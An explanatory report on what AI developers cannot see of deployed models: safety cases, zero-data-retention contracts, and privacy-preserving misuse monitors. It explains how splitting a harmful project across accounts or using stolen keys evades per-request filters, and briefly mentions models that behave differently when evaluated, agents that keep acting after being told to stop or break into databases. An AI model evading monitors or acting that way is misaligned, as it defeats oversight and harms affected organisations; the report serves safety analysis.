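# What AI developers cannot see: gaps in the field evidence about deployed and open-weight models

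## What do developers learn from models in use, and why does it matter for safety arguments?

Field evidence about an AI model is what people learn about its safety from its use, rather than from its developer's tests before release. Developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI get this evidence mainly from records of what users asked and what the model answered, from automated filters that flag suspicious requests, and from outsiders who report problems. These sources miss a good deal of use. Some customers have contracts under which the developer keeps no copy of their conversations. Others run the model on a cloud company's computers or on their own, and some models circulate as files that anyone can download. An observability gap is any use of a model that its developer cannot examine, or can examine only in part.

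Evidence from models in use matters because tests before release leave a lot open. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives several reasons. Testers mostly work in controlled settings, a model may respond differently to the same input, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), both NIST's guidance on generative AI and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models call for monitoring after release.

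### The parts of a safety case

In a safety case, a developer sets out its evidence and reasoning to show that the risks of using a system for a particular purpose are acceptably low. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to the energy, petrochemical and transport industries, where companies used to show that a product was safe by following fixed design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave nobody a reason to examine the whole system, and safety cases developed as an alternative. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, because the system is considered unsafe until the developer makes a persuasive argument that it is safe.

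The claim is what the developer wants to establish, for instance that the system has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The evidence is the observable facts that bear on the claim, such as test results. The argument connects the two, usually by splitting the claim into smaller claims that together imply it. Buhl and colleagues add a fourth component, the scope, which sets out the conditions under which the case holds. These include whether the developer will release the model's weights (its trained parameters) or serve the model only through an API, which other companies' software uses to send it requests.

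Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, is a convenient example, partly because outsiders have reviewed it closely in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Google DeepMind claims that the model cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. It argues that causing such harm would require both great stealth and an understanding of the model's own situation, and it uses tests on stand-in tasks as evidence that the model lacks at least one of them. Safety researchers call this an inability argument, meaning that the model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm.

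The reviewers first used real events to challenge the premise about stealth, without disputing the test scores. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. This required no concealment, only access to a privileged channel and a failure of ordinary controls. So a field event, even one that involved no AI model, can reveal a flaw in an argument that further testing of the model would not have found.

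### Support, and a reason to revise

Field data can support a claim in a safety case or prompt the developer to change the case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) counts operational and field data, such as logs and drift reports, as one type of evidence alongside tests and benchmark comparisons. Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case as a living document. A developer that estimated before release how often its model refuses harmful requests should keep measuring the actual rate after release. It should also decide in advance which events, such as a new jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safeguards), require an update to the case.

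Engineers call a case that changes in this way a dynamic safety case. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) credits the idea to Denney and colleagues, and works out how evidence from a running system should raise or lower confidence in a single claim. Much of the detailed work concerns self-driving vehicles. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) starts from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that requires manufacturers to attach measurable indicators to the claims in a safety case. Each indicator has a threshold. The manufacturer collects readings from the fleet, analyses any breach and responds by rewriting the safety case, updating the software or, in an extreme case, grounding the vehicles.

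Two features of this scheme carry over to AI. First, an indicator that breaches its threshold shows that the claim has failed, but one that stays within it does not show that the claim holds, because the claim can fail in ways the indicator does not detect. Second, UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, which count losses that have already happened, from leading indicators, which give warning beforehand, and forbids manufacturers to rely on lagging indicators alone. A count of reported incidents is a lagging indicator. Ratiu and colleagues also propose an alarm that goes off when a loss occurs and no indicator lower in the argument had moved, though it works only if somebody learns of the loss.

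A car maker is well placed to gather field evidence because its vehicles send data back to it. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) calls this evidence the primary source of knowledge for improving a vehicle's safety argument once the vehicle is on the road. AI developers can collect comparable data on some uses of their models but none on the rest.

Some safety arguments need evidence from deployed models more than others. An inability argument relies mostly on tests. Buhl and colleagues expect that, as models grow more capable, such arguments will be replaced by arguments that safeguards keep a dangerous capability in check, which rely much more on what happens after release. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full case of this kind for an assistant that a developer serves through its own API. One of its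 claims is that once the developer identifies that risk is rising towards the limit, it will correct the deployment within a set period, with one month used as a placeholder. Part of the warning comes from a red team that the developer pays to attack its safeguards, which continues its attacks after release and searches black markets and social media for new methods. Part comes from filters that log harmful requests in real traffic. The developer responds by hardening the safeguards or restricting access. A developer that cannot see the traffic loses some of the warning. If it has published the weights, it also cannot apply either fix to copies already downloaded. The paper does not cover arguments for open-weight models.

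Company policy is looser than either proposal. Google DeepMind once promised in its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy for its most capable models, that the safety case "will be updated through red-teaming". The framework later changed this to say that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how such policies change between versions, classes this as a weakening. The external reviewers of the Gemini safety case wanted it to state which observed behaviour would make it invalid.

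### The argument under test

Suppose that a model has been in use for a year and the developer knows of no serious incident. It is tempting to count this in the model's favour, and the reasoning, written out, goes like this:

1. If the model were causing serious incidents, someone would notice them and report them, and the developer would hear.
2. The developer has heard of none.
3. So the model has not caused serious incidents.
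4. If a model has caused no serious incidents so far, the risk from its continued use is low.
5. So the risk from this model is low.

Probably no developer would rest a whole safety case on the record of past incidents, but it does appear as one consideration among several. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage from Google DeepMind's framework on judging whether safeguards are adequate. According to the passage, the "historical incidence" of related events may suggest a high or low likelihood of misuse, and the safeguards would then have to be stronger, "or not as strong". Under that wording, a clean record can justify weaker safeguards.

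The inference from the past to the future can be challenged for familiar reasons, since attackers learn and customers connect the model to new tools. But the claim that someone would notice and report a problem is the one that depends on what a developer can see, and it involves several separate events.

### From a harm to a revised argument

In a hypothetical case, a fraudster uses a model to write messages in a bank's name, and a pensioner loses her savings. Six things would have to happen for this fraud to change anyone's safety argument.

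1. The harm occurs. Here, the pensioner pays.
2. It leaves a trace. The message sits on her phone, and the fraudster's request may sit in a log, if whoever runs the model keeps one.
3. Someone sees the trace. The pensioner sees the message. Nobody may ever look at the log entry, and so *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how developers should respond to incidents, recommends thresholds that alert a human operator automatically.
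4. Someone links the trace to the model. Nothing in the message gives away which model wrote it, or that a model wrote it at all. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) wants incident reports to name the exact model and system version, which a victim has no way of knowing. Developers can embed a hidden pattern, a watermark, in a model's output to make it traceable, but someone still has to check for it.
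5. Someone reports it. The pensioner will go to her bank or to the police, neither of whom has any particular reason to contact an AI company. Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of information about incidents among the problems that affect every kind of monitoring they looked at.
6. The report reaches the people who maintain the safety argument, and they accept it as real. A complaint that stops at a customer-support desk changes nothing, and neither does one that an analyst files as a false alarm.

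A harm's detection probability is the chance that, once it has occurred, it gets through all the remaining steps. This is found by multiplying the chances of success at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded. If that chance were 80 percent at each of the five steps, about a third of harms would reach the developer (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). The lower the detection probability, the less a clean record proves.

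A defender of the argument can reply that the premise is about serious incidents, which are easy to notice. This is partly true. An attack that shuts down a hospital will leave traces, and professionals will investigate them. But those traces are much less helpful for linking the attack to a model. Investigators of an intrusion find the intruder's software and the addresses it connected to, while any record of a conversation in which a model helped write that software is held by whoever ran the model. Other serious harms go unnoticed for a long time, such as the theft of data that the thief never publishes.

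### What a developer can see

At best, the developer has every prompt and response. For an agent, a model that acts through software tools, the log may also include tool outputs, file operations and network requests (*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, 2026). With these records, a developer can later search for a fraudster's request and confirm that its model answered it. A developer can also learn from conversations without reading them all. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) uses AI assistants to extract general patterns of use from millions of conversations while protecting individual users' privacy, although a summary of patterns is poorly suited to finding a single crime.

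Developers also learn from metadata and classifier flags. Metadata are facts about a request other than its content, such as its time and length, the model used, and perhaps the device, language and region. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) lists those last three among the data that providers of assistants may collect. A flag is the result from a classifier, an automated filter that checks requests or responses. From metadata and flags, a developer can tell that an account sends thousands of requests a night or triggers the fraud filter twice a week, but not whether the account belongs to a criminal or to a bank training its staff.

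Below that, the developer depends on reports from customers, victims, journalists and researchers, so someone else has to see the trace, link it to the model and pass it on. At the lowest level, harm may occur while the developer has no record of it and receives no report.

Which of these applies depends largely on how the model reaches its users. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes the company that develops a model from the one that hosts it (runs it on servers) and the one that builds the application people use. One company can do all three, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The table extends this scheme to five common routes.

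| Route to the user | Who runs the model | Who holds the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's consumer app | The developer | The developer |
| Developer's API | The developer | The developer, as far as its contract lets it keep them, and the company behind the application |
| Cloud reseller | The cloud company | The cloud company and the company behind the application |
| On-premises or classified network | The customer | The customer |
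| Downloadable weights | Anyone with a copy: a cloud company, a business, a private person | Whoever runs that copy, if they keep logs at all |

Duolingo Max, a language-learning application that Stein and colleagues describe as running on OpenAI's GPT-4, uses the API route. Mistral, a French developer, took the reseller route when Microsoft hosted its Mistral Large model on the Azure cloud. Logs exist on the reseller route, but *Deployment Corrections* points out that a developer needs the host's cooperation, and probably a data-sharing agreement, to monitor for misuse. Customers choose on-premises installation to keep data on site, which is also much of the reason the developer sees little of how the model is used. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists work with sensitive data that must stay on particular premises among the main uses for models that people can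 run themselves.

When someone rents a cloud server to run an open-weight model, the host still has usage data. On privately owned hardware, the hosts are many and small, and Stein and colleagues doubt that anyone could collect their data at scale. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model it hosts, including investigating abuse and revoking access, and notes that the developer loses all of these abilities for each copy that someone downloads.

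Developers often release a model through several of these routes at once. A developer may offer it in its own app, sell it through its API and license it to two cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon. When that developer reports that it knows of no serious incident, most of its knowledge comes from the app and the API. The claim that someone would have noticed may be reasonable for the app. For the cloud customers, it depends on whether the cloud companies would notice an incident and tell the developer.

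## What does zero data retention hide from the developer?

A developer that serves a model from its own computers processes every request, so in principle it could record them all. Its contracts with business customers often prevent this. Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contract setting under which the provider does not store prompts or responses once it has processed a request. A real-time classifier can still check a request and block it, but nobody at the developer can read the request afterwards.

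OpenAI and Anthropic both offer ZDR, with exceptions that differ enough to matter.

### OpenAI's API settings

As of late 2026, OpenAI's API documentation distinguished two kinds of stored data. Abuse-monitoring logs, which OpenAI uses to enforce its usage policies, may contain prompts, responses, and metadata derived from them, such as classifier results. Application state is data OpenAI stores to make a feature work, such as an earlier answer that a later request will build on.

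By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days on nearly every API feature. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or a third party. A customer who wants less logging has to apply for it.

| Setting | Prompts and responses that OpenAI keeps | Who at OpenAI may read them | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and application state | Staff, within limits that OpenAI sets for each service | Nobody needs to apply |
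| Modified Abuse Monitoring | Application state, but nothing in the abuse logs | No abuse log for staff to read | The customer applies and OpenAI approves |
| Zero Data Retention | Nothing, on eligible features | Nobody | The customer applies and OpenAI approves |
| Safety Retention | Content that classifiers mark as a possible violation | Human reviewers | OpenAI, for a particular customer and model, with written notice in advance |
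| Suspected child sexual abuse image | The image, under every setting above | Human reviewers | OpenAI; customers cannot opt out |

Modified Abuse Monitoring and ZDR both exclude the customer's content from abuse-monitoring logs, but they differ in application state. A customer with Modified Abuse Monitoring can still have OpenAI store its responses for 30 days in order to continue a conversation, while under ZDR OpenAI overrides any instruction to store them. Even under ZDR, OpenAI stores uploaded files, batch jobs and the customer's examples for fine-tuning (training a model further) until the customer deletes them.

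Under Safety Retention, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring from a specific customer, for specific models, where this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep and read whatever its classifiers mark as a possible violation. This helps once OpenAI already suspects a customer, but it does not recover earlier conversations, and the written notice would alert a customer who was misusing the models. OpenAI still keeps no text from requests that no classifier marks.

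The exception for child sexual abuse images applies whatever the customer has chosen. OpenAI scans images and files when customers submit them and keeps any image its classifier flags so that a person can review it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that US law requires the company to report apparent child sexual abuse material.

Customers who choose ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring also become responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies and for any moderation and reporting the law requires, so customers do much of the work of noticing harm. OpenAI's documentation doesn't list a duty to tell OpenAI what they find, although the extra requirements that approved customers accept may include one.

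Some customers have reduced logging for reasons unrelated to secrecy. OpenAI lets customers choose the region where it stores their data, but it requires one of these controls for all nine regions outside the United States. In South Korea, for example, the customer must have either Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR. A company in Seoul that only wants its data stored locally will therefore also be excluded from the ordinary abuse logs.

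### Anthropic's terms

Under Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not store a ZDR customer's prompts or responses after returning the answer. Anthropic approves each organisation separately. Its exception is wider than OpenAI's, because if its automated systems flag a session, it may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers for ZDR customers. In practice, Anthropic's ZDR is closer to OpenAI's Safety Retention than to OpenAI's ZDR. A reviewer may see a flagged conversation with Anthropic's Claude, whereas OpenAI normally keeps only the flag from a flagged ZDR conversation.

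Since June 2026, Anthropic has by default refused zero data retention on its most capable models. *Covered Models* lists these as Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors, and requires at least 30 days' retention. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* adds that, by default, no employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers may open a conversation when, for example, automated systems flag it, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

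Customers who qualify for ZDR keep it on every earlier Claude model. For a limited time, eligible customers can also use the Fable models under ZDR for their own internal business applications. Anthropic intends this as an interim step toward Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that stores monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. So in late 2026, ZDR hid much ordinary work on older Claude models from Anthropic, and some work on the newest ones.

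Older models are not necessarily safer. The misuse cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which run from December 2025 to August 2026, all involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, for which ZDR is still available. Timing partly explains this, since Fable 5 came out only in June. Still, the retention rule does not cover the models used in the cases Anthropic chose to describe.

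Anthropic's terms are less clear for customers with no special arrangement. A June 2026 version of *How long do you store my organization's data?* says Anthropic will delete API inputs and outputs within 30 days. *API and data retention*, in a later version, says Anthropic does not retain conversation content by default, except on the Covered Models. The two statements are compatible, since text deleted at once is also deleted within 30 days. But under the second wording, Anthropic may be unable to reread much of its ordinary API traffic on older models, even if the customer did not ask for ZDR.

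### Chat products for businesses

ZDR does not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or the chat interface of Claude Enterprise, which usually leave a longer record than the API does. OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance* states that ChatGPT Enterprise saves chats indefinitely unless users delete them or the company sets its own retention period. According to Slack's listing for the ChatGPT app, the shortest period a workspace can choose is 90 days, and OpenAI removes deleted conversations within 30 days. Anthropic's *Custom Data Retention Controls for Claude Enterprise*, in a version from 2025, also gives indefinite storage as the default. However, qualified Claude Enterprise customers can use Claude Code, a coding agent, under ZDR.

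Here the obstacle is access, because the developer has agreed to look at the record only in limited circumstances. The customer decides how long the record is kept. ConductAtlas, an archive of company policies, reproduces a clause that lets OpenAI run any business data through automated classifiers but limits human review, with the limits depending on the service. The record of a fraud planned in ChatGPT Enterprise could therefore be stored for a year without anyone at OpenAI reading it, unless a classifier or a complaint gave someone a reason to review it.

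### What remains when the text is gone

Under ZDR, the developer still knows a fair amount about the account. OpenAI's documentation describes "system data", which contains no customer content but includes account details, usage statistics, billing information and support requests. The developer also keeps classifier results. Anthropic has stated that, for its commercial plans, it keeps the safety scores of a flagged chat for up to seven years, much longer than the chat itself.

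Such data can show that an account behaves oddly, but often not why. Anthropic writes in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that its customers wanted their own staff to check flags because a person can confirm real misuse and clear false positives. Staff who can see the flag but not the text can't do either with much confidence.

Under ZDR, the developer also cannot search past traffic. If the police brought it the message that cost the pensioner her savings, it would have no stored text to search unless a classifier had flagged the fraudster's request and the contract allowed the developer to keep flagged text. The surviving classifier results are a poor substitute, because a classifier can only record what its designers thought to look for. When investigators learn of a new kind of fraud in October, they cannot run a new filter over September's traffic.

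### A project divided among many requests

The AI companies themselves emphasize a different loss. Some misuse looks harmless in each request, so a filter that checks one request at a time can't detect it.

Suppose a harmful project needs answers to 20 questions. Many people ask each question for good reasons, but people working on the project are three times as likely to ask it as everyone else. Suppose also that one user in a million is working on such a project. These numbers are invented, and the arithmetic treats the questions as independent.

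- A filter that checks a single request can raise its estimate from one in a million to about three in a million. No sensible filter would block a request on that basis.
- If the person spreads the questions over five accounts, with four questions each, someone who examines one account as a whole gets a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. The estimate is now about one in 12,000, still far too low to act on.
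- Someone who can put all five accounts together gets a factor of 3 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 3.5 billion. The odds are now roughly 3,500 to 1 that this person is working on the project.

Real questions are not independent, because a student who asks one is more likely to ask the next. The true odds would therefore be much lower than 3,500 to 1, but the order of the three results would not change. Almost all the evidence is in the combination of questions, and only cross-session detection, which compares many requests over time or across accounts, can find it.

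Under ZDR, the developer does not keep the text needed for that comparison. In principle, it could save a suspicion score for every request, however low, and add the scores up later without keeping any text. This would require a classifier built in advance for that kind of project and a way to tell that the five accounts belong together. Anthropic keeps classifier results under ZDR, but its public terms do not specify whether these include low scores for unflagged requests.

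OpenAI and Anthropic agree about the problem. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that its existing ZDR-compatible checks evaluate each interaction individually. It was announcing Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across interactions without showing its staff the content. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they may point to an attack.

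Anthropic's examples include best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. A per-request filter treats the successful version as a single request that passed, without connecting it to the hundreds of failed attempts that would reveal the attacker. OpenAI adds a case that involves no bad intent by the customer, in which an agent keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. A check on any one of the agent's steps might find nothing wrong. ZDR therefore leaves a gap in the evidence about how models behave, as well as about how people misuse them.

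Ordinary logs do not close the gap completely. Someone who asks one of the 20 questions every two weeks would never have more than three of them in a 30-day log at once, and with three questions the factor is 27.

### Are ZDR customers a low risk?

Developers can reasonably argue that ZDR loses them little field evidence, because it covers the traffic in which misuse is least likely. OpenAI requires prior approval, and Anthropic's *Zero data retention* describes an eligibility check before the company enables the setting for Claude Code. Consumer plans, which anyone with a payment card can buy, have never had it. The organisations that ask for it are typically banks, hospitals and law firms, which have legal duties of confidentiality. They know who their employees are, often monitor them already, and have a lot to lose from a scandal. A criminal who wants anonymity is unlikely to apply. Real-time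 filters also continue to run, and the customer may keep its own logs.

Much of this defence is persuasive, at least for a bank whose employees use a model for internal work. It is weaker when the approved customer builds a product for the public. OpenAI has then vetted the company but not the thousands of people who use its application, though the contract makes the company answerable for them. Anthropic seems to recognise the difference, since it limits its temporary ZDR on the Fable models mainly to customers' internal applications. The companies' public pages also don't explain what the vetting involves, so it is hard to judge how much it screens out.

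Anthropic replies more directly that the person using a vetted account may not be the customer. Its announcement of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards reported substantial evidence of attempted misuse over the preceding months, some of it involving enterprise customers' stolen or misappropriated credentials. Anthropic said these cases were difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's risk assessment, highlights the case in which an attacker uses a stolen account or API key (the code that identifies a paying customer's software) against the customer's own systems, employees or clients. Anthropic reports that it has seen such attacks in real use and caught several of them only by looking at activity in aggregate.

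Vetting the bank doesn't help if someone steals its API key, because the thief gets both the bank's approval and the privacy terms it negotiated. The developer could probably still detect a careless thief from the remaining metadata, since the requests would arrive at unusual hours and run up the bill. A thief who kept to the bank's usual volume and hours would be much harder to detect.

Nobody outside the companies can tell how common this is. Anthropic's announcement gives no number of cases. The cases it caught by looking across activity presumably came from traffic it had records of, so they don't show how often the same thing happens to customers under ZDR. Anthropic has some credibility here because its argument goes against its commercial interests. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote in its risk report that mandatory retention "will be unpopular" and that it expected real risks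 to its business, especially if competitors did not follow. But it has since temporarily let eligible customers use its most capable generally available models under ZDR, so it evidently considers the danger tolerable for those customers for now.

The size of the gap also depends on how much use falls under ZDR, but neither OpenAI's documentation of its data controls nor Anthropic's retention pages give a share of traffic. The closest evidence is about demand. Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers, and its conversations included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. This shows that large companies care about retention, but not how much of their traffic falls under ZDR, because a company can discuss retention with Anthropic while sending it very little traffic or while sending a lot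 through products that keep logs.

Even a published figure for the share of traffic under ZDR would not be enough to estimate how many harms a developer is missing. That depends on the share of harms that occur under ZDR, which could be well below the share of traffic if the vetting works, or well above it if thieves seek out these accounts. The developer has agreed not to keep the conversations that would settle the question.

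## Can misuse be detected if the developer never holds the data?

In 2026, Anthropic built Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and OpenAI built Private Safety Processing (PSP). Both systems are meant to find misuse that spans many requests without showing the conversations to the developer's staff. The customer can store the text, while software reads it over time and raises alerts. These systems probably recover much of the detection that zero data retention gives up, though they recover less of the evidence a developer would want for a safety argument, because the developer learns that something happened but very little about what it was.

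### The dispute over retention

Anthropic started with a simpler remedy. From 9 June 2026, it required 30 days' retention of prompts and responses for its Mythos-class models, the most capable tier, on every platform. The rule affected only organisations that had zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic's reason was that some attacks, such as state espionage and data extortion campaigns, show up only across many requests.

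Many of those organisations understood the reason for the rule but found it burdensome. According to Anthropic, a company that adds another holder of sensitive data has to notify all its customers, update contracts and meet internal requirements for storing and auditing the data. This was especially difficult for regulated industries.

OpenAI previewed PSP on 19 August as a way to keep offering ZDR. According to The Next Web, the *Wall Street Journal* read this as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers. Anthropic announced EFS on 1 September and, in the meantime, gave eligible customers ZDR on its Fable models. Some of the press took this as a retreat, as did Willing (2026) in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, but it was only a partial one. The Stack reported at the time that customers would still have to store data that Anthropic's systems could monitor,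 though in their own cloud accounts. The storage period is still 30 days, according to Metz's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

By the end of November both systems were in limited use. OpenAI had begun rolling out PSP in September, according to iXBT's *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), and OpenAI's documentation from early November sets out what customers need to use it. Anthropic released an early version of EFS on 23 November. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes this as a public beta that covers Anthropic's, Amazon's and Google's platforms, with Microsoft's to follow.

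Both companies have also referred customers to technical papers. OpenAI promised one for September, and its documentation now cites an appendix to that paper. In July, Anthropic's retention page directed readers to a paper in its Trust Center on the threat model for retained data, but the October version of the page no longer mentions it.

The temporary ZDR arrangement also leaves a gap, because Anthropic's filters check requests to the newest Fable models one at a time, a method Anthropic had called insufficient when it explained the June rule. EFS cannot close this gap afterwards, because it cannot search conversations that Anthropic did not keep. The arrangement was still running in late November, by which time Anthropic had extended it to Fable 5.2. Certain products built on Claude may also offer it to their own business customers.

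### How the two systems work

A group of large American banks helped Anthropic with the design. Their questions, as their representative put them in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026), were who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and when a human may look. Customers can choose their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review separately. With all three switched on, EFS works like this:

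1. The customer's staff or software sends a request to Claude. Real-time classifiers check it, as they do under ZDR.
2. The prompt and response go to the customer's own cloud account, where the customer's key encrypts them. According to Anthropic, neither it nor the cloud company keeps a copy after the transfer.
3. Monitoring software reads the stored conversations in occasional 15-minute scans. It looks for patterns that suggest stolen credentials, attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, or an agent going beyond what its user intended.
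4. When it finds one, it creates an alert record that contains no prompts or responses. The customer can feed the record into its usual security software. (Anthropic calls this record a "Safety Case", which is a different use of the term.)
5. The customer's staff look up the conversations in their own storage and decide what to do.
6. Anthropic receives an alert as well, but cannot open the conversations.

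Step 6 seems to have been added late, or at least disclosed late. In September Anthropic said the flags went directly to customers and did not mention receiving any itself. In November Jon Turow, its head of safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that Anthropic would also get an alert. On Amazon's and Google's platforms, the cloud company operates the monitoring.

PSP begins much the same way. A customer with ZDR sets up storage that it controls. OpenAI's automated systems check each interaction as it arrives and also read related interactions in that storage. When they find a risk, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI uses those two labels to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that disagrees can investigate using its own records and choose to send OpenAI the relevant conversations.

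OpenAI has a second version for data on its own servers, called Private Retention with PSP. It reserves the right to require particular customers to use this version for particular models, with written notice, so its offer of ZDR is conditional. In August, OpenAI said that customers would control the keys to data stored this way. In its November documentation, it promises encryption without saying who holds the keys, and it rules out human review except where the law requires it. It also says it may retain flagged content and a sample of requests for automated review, so the software may not have every conversation to compare.

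| | Plain 30-day retention on Anthropic's platform | EFS with every option on | ZDR with PSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations are | Anthropic's servers | The customer's cloud account | Storage the customer controls |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic, though eligible customers can add their own | The customer | The customer, who controls the storage |
| What the software reads | Conversations from the past 30 days | A rolling window of the stored conversations | Related interactions |
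| Who can read a flagged conversation | A small group of approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |
| What the developer learns | What the user asked and the model answered | That the software raised an alert | The alert's category and severity |

### How much detection comes back

Software that can read a month of conversations together can, in principle, find a project that someone has divided into harmless-looking questions. It can also detect a change in how an API key is used. Anthropic's September threat report described an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A filter that sees one request at a time is unlikely to recognise such an operation.

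Developers may also regain some ability to detect past misuse, since they could presumably update the monitoring software and scan whatever data customers still store.

Keeping the data in separate accounts may still make some misuse harder to detect. Suppose a thief steals API keys from five companies and divides a 20-question project among them. Each company's store then holds four of the questions, probably too few to raise an alert. If Anthropic held all five sets of conversations, its software could compare them. EFS or PSP could do the same only if the software sent weak signs of misuse from each customer's data to a central system, and neither company's announcement describes this. This doesn't matter for a thief with one stolen key, but it could matter a lot for an organised group with many.

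It is also unclear how far back the software checks. Help Net Security pointed out in September that Anthropic had not said how long its rolling window was, or argued that detection needed 30 days in particular. But plain 30-day retention is no better against a patient attacker.

If the software works, it could detect misuse within a single customer's traffic nearly as well as a developer could with its own logs. Neither announcement includes a detection rate.

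### The case for leaving the data with the customer

The customers had good reasons to object to plain retention. Many work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug safety reports, and their own staff already have the training and clearance to handle it. For European buyers, retention by the provider is also difficult to approve under the EU's data protection law and the rules for health and financial records. People with access to stored data also sometimes abuse it. The Next Web gives the example of the surveillance company Flock Safety, which cut its retention period to seven days in August after dozens of cases of police abuse.

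The customer's reviewers may also be better at judging whether flagged activity is misuse. If the software flags an attempt to break into a server, a bank's security team can check whether the bank had hired someone to test it, while a reviewer at Anthropic would have to guess from the text.

Strict retention rules can also reduce how much use the developer can see. Help Net Security reported that the June rule had left regulated companies unable to use the new models. These companies can stay on an older Claude model under ZDR, switch to a provider with looser terms, or run an open-weight model on their own machines, where the developer monitors nothing. If EFS leads them to use a monitored model instead, cross-session detection covers more AI use than it would have under the stricter rule.

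All this assumes that the software does what the companies claim. A customer has to trust that it sends out an alert and nothing else. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, considers the approach entirely feasible and thinks the hard part is verifying it, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026).

OpenAI's engineers are working on that problem. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads the company's Private Stack team, proposes confidential computing, which runs software inside protected hardware that even the machine's operator can't access. Remote attestation would let an outsider confirm which program is running there. Tetali expects this to give customers stronger guarantees than a policy can, and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges.

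In late November OpenAI began a small trial of Private Inference, which uses confidential computing to hide prompts and responses from the company even while its model processes them. OpenAI would then know only what its software was built to report.

### What the developer still does not learn

Gogia described the disagreement in August as one about who holds the case. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has largely adopted OpenAI's position.

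An alert may be enough to stop a thief, but anyone maintaining a safety argument also needs to know, for example, whether the misuse was real, how much the model helped, and how the attacker got past the safeguards. Alert counts are a poor guide even to how much real misuse there is. Suppose the software examines a million accounts, 100 of which involve serious misuse. It catches 80 of those and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. The developer receives about 1,080 alerts, about 1,000 of them false. If misuse doubled, the total would rise only 7 percent, to about 1,160, and a change in how customers use the model could easily cause the same increase.

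These numbers are invented, and severity ratings would help if most of the false alarms were rated low. But the customers hold the information needed to tell 80 real cases from 160, and each customer knows only about its own cases.

The loss is probably greatest when the model itself misbehaves. EFS can flag an agent that exploits a software vulnerability to get into an internal database without permission. To find out why, the developer's engineers would want to read the whole session, including the agent's instructions and the obstacles it met. But the session also describes a hole in the customer's security, and the customer's lawyers may not want to send it to anyone. Some customers will share it anyway because they want the fault fixed, but the developer would then learn only from those customers.

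According to Help Net Security, the developer also does not use EFS data to train models or classifiers. This is a reasonable promise to a bank, but an attack the software missed in one customer's account won't become a training example for the next version unless the customer or someone else supplies it.

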